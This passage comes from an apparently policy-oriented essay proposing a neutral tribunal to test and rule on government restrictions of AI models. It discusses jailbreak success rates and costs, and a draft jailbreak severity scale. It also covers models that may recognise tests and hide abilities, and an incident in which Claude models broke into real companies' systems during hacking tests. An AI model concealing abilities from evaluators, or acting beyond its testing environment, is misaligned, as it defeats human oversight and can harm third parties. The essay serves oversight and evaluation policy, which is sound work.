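*H* should include only the harm that this model adds. If attackers can do nearly the same damage with other models, *H* might be just $1 million a day, and the threshold would rise to 91%. Anthropic's claim that its small Haiku model could reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report suggested that *H* would be low even if the jailbreak worked perfectly.

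Nobody can estimate *H* precisely for a new kind of attack. Suppose officials think it is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher than $990 million. The threshold would be about 9% for the low figure and 0.1% for the high one. The right threshold is 0.2%, which is based on the average harm of about $5 billion a day, not the midpoint of the two percentages. This kind of uncertainty favours a restriction because the high estimate accounts for most of the average.

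It also makes it easy for governments to justify almost any order, since an official who can assume an enormous *H* needs hardly any evidence that the model is dangerous. A panel should therefore ask how officials made their estimate of *H*, including which attack they have in mind, how many people could carry it out and what those people could do without the model.

Existing tribunals weigh the same quantities, though not in numbers. Before CAS grants urgent relief, it considers whether the athlete would suffer irreparable harm, how likely the athlete is to win, and whether the athlete's interests outweigh those of others. In its five-day review, the NTSB in effect sets *p* at 100% and asks only whether the alleged conduct is dangerous enough to justify acting now. This may be reasonable when *H* is so large that even a small chance of danger justifies a restriction. When the threshold is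 30% or 40%, the judge also needs to look at the evidence for the charge. The Transport Workers Union proposed a similar requirement in aviation, under which the FAA would have to show that it would probably win.

A low threshold makes fast review especially valuable, because most of the models officials restrict will turn out to be safe. If the government issues 100 orders, each against a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 98 will be mistakes. In the invented example, each mistake costs $600 million if the review takes 60 days but only $100 million if it takes ten. If *H* were only $10 million, the threshold would be 50%. Officials would then restrict only models that were more likely dangerous than not, so they would make fewer mistakes and a quick review would save less.

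The review doesn't have to remove all doubt. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and the panel orders a test that every safe model passes. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass cuts the chance of danger to 0.2%, below the 1% threshold, and the panel can release the model. If it catches only 40%, a pass leaves the chance at 1.2%, so the restriction should stay. With these figures, a test has to catch slightly more than half of dangerous models for a pass to bring the chance below 1%.

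The calculation shows when to restrict a model, but not who should pay if the restriction was a mistake. In aviation, a certificate holder who wins against the FAA can recover legal fees, but not lost business, if the agency's case was not substantially justified. Only individuals and smaller organisations are eligible. American civil courts often require a party seeking a temporary order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

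Full compensation would make officials take the developer's losses seriously. But when the threshold is 1%, the government would have to pay after nearly every order, including the many that were reasonable when it issued them, and it might hesitate to act against a dangerous model. A more practical rule would have the developer bear the loss for a short, fixed period, after which the order would lapse unless the panel had found the government's evidence strong enough to extend it. Days when the developer is withholding evidence the panel has requested should not count toward that period, or a company could get its model back by stalling.

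## How can a panel test a claim about a model in days?

If an order lapses unless a panel upholds it, the panel needs a test it can finish before the deadline. This is often possible because testers can run many copies of an AI model at once. Agreeing on what to test is harder, and so is knowing how much to trust a test that finds nothing.

### Turning an accusation into a test

Suppose the government complains that the hypothetical model Tern "gives attackers a dangerous new ability" against water-treatment plants. No experiment could refute this claim, because it doesn't specify whether the attackers are teenagers or a foreign army, or what the ability is new compared with. After the panel makes the government specify the conditions and the baseline, the claim might become "With the government's jailbreak, Tern as sold on 1 March writes working attacks on these water-treatment controllers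 at least five percentage points more often than the best model on sale before it."

Both sides should also agree in writing what each possible result would mean. Otherwise a company that loses can object that the controllers were unrealistically easy to attack, and a government that loses can object that the testers lacked skill. Either objection may be right, but they should raise it before anyone knows the result. Somebody has to choose the five points, too. Developers' own safety frameworks would help more with this if they set numerical thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

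The testers then repeat the government's experiment with the same prompts and settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that these reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original test or a result that depends on minor wording choices. If nobody can reproduce the result, the panel can send the complaint back within days.

If the result holds up, the testers give the same task to the older model, to other public models and to someone using ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic made a similar comparison in the Fable 5 dispute, but in this test the panel would choose the models and publish the number of attempts. The testers should also try harder targets, because the government is usually worried about more than the examples in its report.

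Comparisons go faster if somebody has already tested the other models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs each new release on the same benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how well 54 models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. A panel could keep similar results for the attacks it expects to rule on.

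A ten-day schedule seems feasible for a claim like the one about Tern. The panel could settle the wording in two days, reproduce the result on the third, spend four days on comparisons and harder targets, and use the last three to hear comments and write its ruling. If each attempt takes two hours and the testers run 50 at once, 800 attempts take 32 hours.

### How many attempts are enough?

The government's laboratory got a working attack from Tern in 6 of 40 attempts, and the company reported 5 of 40 for the older model. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small, or hide a much larger one. If two models succeed at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in *n* attempts each, the 95% range for the true gap is roughly:

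(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true gap. The table shows the formula's results for the original figures and for two possible outcomes of a larger test.

| Attempts on each model | Tern's successes | Older model's successes | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
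|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | −12.6 to 17.6 |
| 400 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5.9 to 14.1 |
| 400 | 60 | 60 | 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 |

The two sides might have agreed that the government wins if the whole range is above five points and the company wins if the whole range is below. The government would then win in the second row, and the company would narrowly win in the third. The first row would be inconclusive, so the side with the burden of proof would lose.

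The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the testers made 20 attempts on each of 20 controllers, and Tern beat three every time and the others never. That is still 60 successes in 400, but the testers have learned about only 20 controllers. The range for Tern's success rate would be about 5% to 36%, whereas 400 independent attempts would give 12% to 19%. So it's better to try many targets a few times each than one target hundreds of times.

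The panel also has to decide how persistent an attacker to assume. In Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test, 1.4% of attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attackers improve their chances by learning from their failures, but the developer may also notice them and close their accounts.

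Another useful measure is how much a jailbreak costs. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) range from $24 to more than $14,000. All four models have weaknesses, but almost any criminal could afford to jailbreak the cheapest one.

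Testers need human participants to measure how much skill an attack takes. The usual method is a controlled study in which some participants have the model and others have only existing tools. Suppose 9 of 20 beginners succeed with Tern and 2 of 20 succeed without it. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 60, so even a small study can detect a large effect. The study would fit into the schedule only if the panel had recruited the beginners in advance and the task took them no more than a few days.

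### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

A working attack on a target the model has never seen is strong evidence of an ability, but it can still mislead. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to check whether hacking exercises measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. A laboratory copy of a controller may lack the defences of a real plant, and a skilled tester may have done part of the work. The panel can check for these problems by examining the record of the successful attempt.

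A failed attempt to find a weakness proves much less than a successful one. If a company reports no successes in 500 attempts, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%, by a rule of thumb. But that limit applies only to the methods the testers used. Britain's AI Security Institute needed days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak beyond single exchanges, so a team that stopped after one day might have missed the more serious weakness. A tester with $1,000 to spend on each of FAR.AI's four models would probably have concluded that the strongest one was secure.

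The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might more often be aware of being tested, than the company believes. Anthropic can examine its models more closely than any outside panel can, and it still can't rule this out, though that isn't evidence that any particular model hid an ability.

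Models can also misjudge whether their surroundings are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A panel therefore can't assume that a model believes what testers tell it, or that it behaves the same way inside and outside a simulation. The panel also needs an isolated test network ready before the first complaint, because testers who set one up in a rush could cause the kind of attack they are investigating.

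Testers can make a negative result more convincing by removing signs of a test, disguising the task as ordinary work, and trying a version of the model without safeguards. They can also briefly train the model on similar tasks. If its success rate then jumps, either the model was holding back or the testers had failed to draw the ability out. This training needs the developer's help and might use up most of the ten days, so the panel should save it for claims about very serious harm.

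If none of these attempts reveals the ability, the panel can report who tried, with what access and for how long, but it should not report that the ability is absent.

### A severity scale written by the companies

Even a clear test result doesn't show how serious a jailbreak is. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors rate a jailbreak by adding up its scores on four criteria.

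| Criterion | What assessors ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does the same technique unlock? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
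| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

These criteria are sensible, and the testers' results could provide evidence for all of them. Capability gain is the same as marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have scored highly on capability gain, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

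If the assessors score capability gain as zero, they stop and give the jailbreak the lowest level. An assessor who accepted Anthropic's comparison in the Fable 5 dispute would have stopped before checking what else the jailbreak could unlock. A panel using the scale should score capability gain only after it has tried the jailbreak on harder tasks.

Discoverability has a different weakness, because it depends partly on who is keeping the technique secret. Even if a trusted finder keeps quiet, an adversary could find the same technique independently. The panel could measure how likely that is by giving a separate team a few days to get past the same safeguard without seeing the original technique.

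The draft allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's total score for several reasons, such as a flaw that will take a long time to fix, but never to lower it. This stops a developer from arguing a high score down. But the draft does not identify who decides, so a developer could assign low scores at the start, and a government could raise almost any score by arguing that the formula underestimates the danger.

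By November the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by criteria close to those in Anthropic's draft. Support from more companies should make the scale easier to adopt, but the firms whose products it rates would still have written it.

Both scales draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. An association of incident-response teams maintains CVSS, so no software company can change the scoring when it dislikes a result. A jailbreak scale also needs an independent owner. The owner should publish a dated list of the tools that count as already available, or each side will choose the baseline that suits it. It should also give the same past jailbreaks to several assessors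 who can't consult each other. If one assessor rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and another CJS-3, the scale isn't reliable enough to use in deciding whether a product stays on sale.

Elected governments should choose which level justifies an order, since that is a policy question. Microsoft, one of Anthropic's partners on the scale, seems to accept this general division of labour. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should build on industry standards while keeping authority over requirements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would go further and have federal agencies and national laboratories write a hazard scale within six months. That would reduce the companies' influence, but it would give control of the scale to the government, the other party in these disputes. A panel could use either scale if an independent body had tested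 it and controlled later changes.

### What can outside testers see?

Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessors work with public information and the product anyone can buy. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A panel with ten days will have to take some things on trust, and it should list them in its ruling.

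The panel first needs the version of the model that the claim is about. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders often struggle to get a near-identical version and a full record of the original test. Because developers often replace safeguards, the company should have to preserve the disputed version and its safeguards from the day of the complaint. It should also have to let the testers use the model both as sold and with the safeguards off, since testing without safeguards shows what the model might do after a successful jailbreak.

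Logs can show whether anyone has already used the jailbreak, but a company's own search may miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during its hacking tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic disclosed the mistake itself, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. Still, it found the fourth incident only because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders, which is a good reason to let the panel's testers choose their own searches.

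Trade secrets are an easier obstacle to manage. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a few auditors sign a strict nondisclosure agreement and read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The same approach could work for classified evidence if some panel members and testers had security clearances. For example, the government could give a secret jailbreak to cleared testers, who would report how often it worked without describing it. If a party won't show its evidence to anyone neutral, the panel should not count that evidence in the party's favour.

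Access to models currently depends mostly on the developer's goodwill. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to his organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, so less established researchers probably fare worse. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised government partners early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. This should improve the government's evidence, but it does not give a neutral panel access.

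### When the proof stays secret

In December 2026 the public had to judge a technical finding without seeing the evidence. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cyber agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

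The confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood the finding, since a specialist agency put its reputation behind it. The companies also moved their switch to newer encryption standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is further evidence of the same thing, because moving the switch forward is expensive and companies seldom do that to support a publicity stunt.

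But the public can't tell from the confirmation how bad the weaknesses are. On 2 December the US government published two notices that seemed to conflict. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true, for instance if the danger is mainly to secrets that must stay safe for many years, but outsiders can only guess at the severity from the wording. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic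 disaster was imminent.

The British agency is also a close partner of the American ones, which matters little here because the companies and both governments agreed that the finding was real. But in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, a developer would probably not accept a secret confirmation from its opponent's ally. A mathematical argument is also easier to confirm than a claim about a model, since experts can check each step and the answer won't change. Even if the panel withheld a jailbreak, it would have to publish the model version, safeguards and baseline that the testers used.

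It's sometimes possible to prove a result without revealing the method. Someone who can split a huge number into its prime factors, which would break one common type of encryption, can prove it by publishing the factors, which anyone can multiply to check. The panel could do something similar with Tern by hiding a random password in a test system and asking the government's testers to retrieve it with the model. A correct password would show that the attack worked, though a neutral observer would have to confirm that Tern had carried it out.

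The panel could keep the full record sealed until the developer had fixed the weakness, but publish a digital fingerprint of the record on the day of its ruling. When the panel released the record, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

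## What keeps the judges independent of labs and of governments?

A panel can test a model properly and still bias its ruling towards whoever pays or can dismiss its members. In a dispute over an AI model, both the developer and the government can apply this pressure. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors lied much less when factories no longer chose or paid them. Protecting judges from a government is harder, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and the ruling probably extends to most similar agencies.

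### Why judges bend

Companies seldom need bribes to capture the officials who oversee them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to win over their regulators because a few companies gain a great deal from each decision, while most people lose too little to notice. The companies supply information, hire lawyers and remember which officials helped them, and hardly anyone else follows the decisions.

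Money can have the same effect on private auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and it ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use the case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to warn that small AI testing organisations may come to depend on the companies whose models they assess.

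### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

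Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for the reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

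Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of particulate (soot and dust) readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
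| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and colleges in the share of all readings within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so it is unlikely that the reform had just attracted more honest auditors.

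About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the difference came from a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the highest readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

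Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had not randomised when it started.

### How much of this would work for AI?

The clearest lesson for AI is that the developer should neither choose nor pay the tester. Weaker remedies may not be enough, since Gujarat's old system already rotated auditors and threatened them with disqualification, and they still misreported on a large scale.

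Random assignment would be less effective in AI because the field is small. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. If only four organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer can build a friendly relationship with all of them, and each tester knows it will soon be assigned the same developer again.

The random checks would also need to be more frequent. At a 20% rate, a Gujarati team that visited 15 factories three times each could expect about nine checks a year. At the same rate, a tester who handled three AI disputes a year would have a 51% chance of going the year without a check. A panel should therefore have a second team repeat part of every test.

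A second team may honestly get a different result, because AI testing has no equivalent of a standard pollution meter. To deal with this, the panel could occasionally give testers a model in which it has planted a weakness. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

The experiment also addressed only the influence of companies. The regulator had agreed to the reform and wanted accurate readings, whereas a government that has already called a model dangerous has a stake in the result. The factories probably cleaned up because they feared punishment, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten the previous year. Honest tests of AI models will likewise change developers' behaviour only if somebody acts on the results.

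### Who pays into the pool?

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors itself. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors, and give them a protected way to report interference.

The plan removes the direct payment that corrupted audits in Gujarat, but it does less about the industry's collective influence. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, would set up the fund and provide the first money. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked a finding could cut the budget by a fifth by leaving.

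A federal clearinghouse would make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh suggest that it accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and collect fees from companies that opt in. Because participation is voluntary, a company could still threaten to leave. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in how this market develops, although their organisations would also face the stricter rules.

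A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing. It would also protect the panel from annual budget fights, which ended the Office of Technology Assessment and later worried the government's AI testers. In February 2025, after reports of planned staff cuts at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, Fortune (2025) quoted policy groups that feared for the institute's work. The institute survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Congress could set the levy rate in law and let the panel spend the money without a yearly vote. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

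### Jobs, shares and access to models

A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, even if the tester is paid from a pool for the current case. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. The *Science* investigation of later payments to FDA panel members gives good reason for concern, but it did not test whether a waiting period would have changed any votes. The evidence for cooling-off periods is therefore weaker than the evidence for changing who pays.

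Long waiting periods would also make recruitment harder in such a small field. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. A two-year ban on joining any lab might deter many of the best testers. A one-year ban on working for the parties to a particular case, with compensation, seems more realistic. Shares are a simpler problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so anyone who still holds them should stay out of cases involving that company or its competitors.

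Developers can also influence testers by deciding who sees a model early. METR has said that it accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses their free computing credits. According to Hatheway, it also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, while organisations without such relationships are often denied full access. METR could lose this access if it offended the companies. That risk did not stop it from publishing its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it is harder to know whether METR has softened other findings, or whether more critical testers never got access.

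The obvious safeguard is a legal right of access, with standard terms that a developer can't renegotiate for each tester. Some developers might still refuse. In Gujarat, factories that failed to submit an audit faced closure, yet about 30% submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others took the risk. A panel would need a penalty it can impose during the case, such as the right to assume the worst about the result of any test the developer blocks.

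### Who can dismiss the judges?

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and upheld the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove commissioners who exercise it.

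Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court takes a broad view of executive power, which includes making rules for private parties, suing in the government's name and deciding cases within an agency. A federal panel that upheld or lifted orders against AI developers would probably be exercising executive power. The National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews emergency orders against pilots, probably does too. If so, the president can now dismiss the board's members at will.

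On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI panel would have no such history. The Court left open whether judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court can keep theirs. Congress could try to create a similar court for AI, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, questioned why the majority's reasoning would not apply to such courts too.

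A body that only advises Congress is easier to protect from presidential dismissals. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. So Congress could probably protect the director of a revived Office of Technology Assessment, but that director could not order anyone to put a model back on sale.

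Congress can also make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval for appointments, a quorum, or more than a simple majority for decisions. A quorum rule could backfire in an AI dispute, because a president who wanted to keep an order in force could dismiss enough members to stop the panel from meeting. But if the order lapsed unless the panel voted to extend it, dismissing those members would end the order. The president could still nominate loyal replacements, but if the law did not allow temporary appointments, a ten-day case might be over before the Senate confirmed them.

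These rules would not have saved the vaccine experts whom Kennedy dismissed in 2025, since he could appoint their successors himself.

### Rulings that an official can overturn

Judges who keep their jobs may still not have the final say. The US Patent Office's administrative patent judges are probably the closest thing the federal government has to a permanent technical tribunal. There are more than 200 of them, and they must have both legal knowledge and scientific ability. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the Patent Office, appoints them, and they usually sit in panels of three.

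In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a medical device company that had lost a patent before one of these panels argued that the judges had too much power for officials the Senate had not confirmed. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, according to Foley & Lardner's *Justices Scale Back “Unreviewable Authority” of Administrative Patent Judges*. It then voted seven to two to let the office's director, whom the Senate does confirm, review and change the judges' decisions.

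An AI panel with similar appointments would face the same problem. If the Commerce Secretary could review its decisions, the department could issue an order, lose before the panel and then reinstate the order. Congress could instead give the power of review to an official in another department. It could also have the Senate confirm the panel's members so that they could make final decisions, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them at will.

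Ordinary federal judges are the most reliably independent because they serve for life. Most of them know little about AI, but they could rely on the panel's published findings and decide whether the government had a good reason to reject those findings. Congress would first have to remove the exemption that prevents courts from reviewing most export-control decisions.

An official can also influence a tribunal by choosing who hears a case. Thomas (2021) pointed out in his dissent in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* that the patent director could already assign judges to cases and, after an unwelcome ruling, add members to the panel and order a rehearing. To prevent this, an AI panel's members should be chosen by public draw, and nobody should be able to add or replace members once a case has begun, except because of illness or a conflict of interest.

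### Can CAISI act as a neutral tester?

Descriptions of CAISI's role are hard to reconcile. When it announced new testing agreements in May 2026, CAISI stressed independent evaluation and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. It also describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, Hatheway notes. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

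The Commerce Department promotes American AI companies and also imposes export controls on them. These roles can conflict even if everyone acts in good faith, so CAISI's researchers could face pressure to play down dangers at some times and exaggerate them at others. The researchers also depend on voluntary agreements for access to models. By May the government had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

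Political control of CAISI tightened during 2026. The administration dropped a plan to have a former Anthropic researcher run it, and the director it chose instead, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (TechNews, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's executive order on AI.

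By October the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the government was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Cairncross was among the officials who pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. If he had accepted Lutnick's invitation by then, he was helping to manage the government's testers while representing one side of the dispute.

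The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that under the White House's unpublished testing framework, outsiders can't even find out who the evaluators are.

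None of this proves that CAISI's researchers have changed a result to please anyone. If Anthropic's account is right, they praised Fable 5's safeguards while their own department was blocking the model, which suggests some professional independence.

Congress has not yet set out CAISI's duties in law, and doing so could make it more credible, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress could also require the centre to publish its methods and results, with dangerous details removed. Even then, CAISI would belong to one side in a dispute between the government and a developer, so a panel should treat it as the government's expert witness and have other testers repeat its main results.

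### Choosing people who know enough

Independent panel members would be easier to find if they didn't all have to be experts on frontier models. The testers need that expertise, but the judges mainly have to decide whether the tests support the claim. The panel could therefore include people who are unlikely to want a job at an AI company, such as a statistician, who can tell whether 6 successes in 40 attempts are meaningfully better than 5 in 40, or a water industry engineer, who can tell whether a laboratory copy of a controller resembles the real one.

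Gujarat used a similar division of labour. The engineering colleges that checked the auditors had plenty of experience measuring pollution, but the rules did not let them audit that class of factory, so they were not competing for the same clients. However, judges from neighbouring fields may miss a problem that only a specialist would recognise, such as signs that a model is hiding an ability. Each side's experts should therefore be able to question the testers in front of the judges.

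The government could also employ more specialists of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could compete with companies for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. The laboratory would give a panel another source of testers, but because it would serve the Commerce Department, it would be more independent of developers than of the government.

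Letting each side strike names from a list would help with both kinds of bias. Suppose the list has nine people, of whom two lean towards the government, two lean towards developers and five are neutral. Each side may strike three. If each removes the two people who lean the other way and one neutral person, three neutral people remain.

The method fails if the list is biased. Suppose seven of the nine candidates lean towards developers and two are neutral. The government can strike only three of the seven, and the developer can strike both neutral candidates and one other. The three who remain will all lean towards developers.

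Whoever compiles the list therefore has more power than either side gets by striking names from it. Neither a government department nor the developers' association should compile it alone. Engineering, statistical and medical societies could each nominate a few people, with nominees' financial interests on public record. American law has let parties help choose technical judges before. Thomas cites a 1793 act that sent rival patent claims to three arbitrators, chosen by either the Secretary of State or the parties, and made their decision final. After *Arthrex*, a modern version might need an official or a court to review the arbitrators' rulings. The arbitrators could still be chosen in a day if the list was ready before the dispute began.

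## What procedures do current laws and bills provide?

No American law yet provides a neutral panel to decide whether an AI model is dangerous. The government relies on a voluntary framework that it keeps secret, and on older powers such as export controls. The leading bill in Congress would give developers a hearing, with deadlines, to challenge an order, but the Commerce Secretary would both issue the order and choose who hears the challenge. The European Union has a panel of outside experts that can issue an alert about a model, but the European Commission decides how to respond.

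### The executive order and its secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

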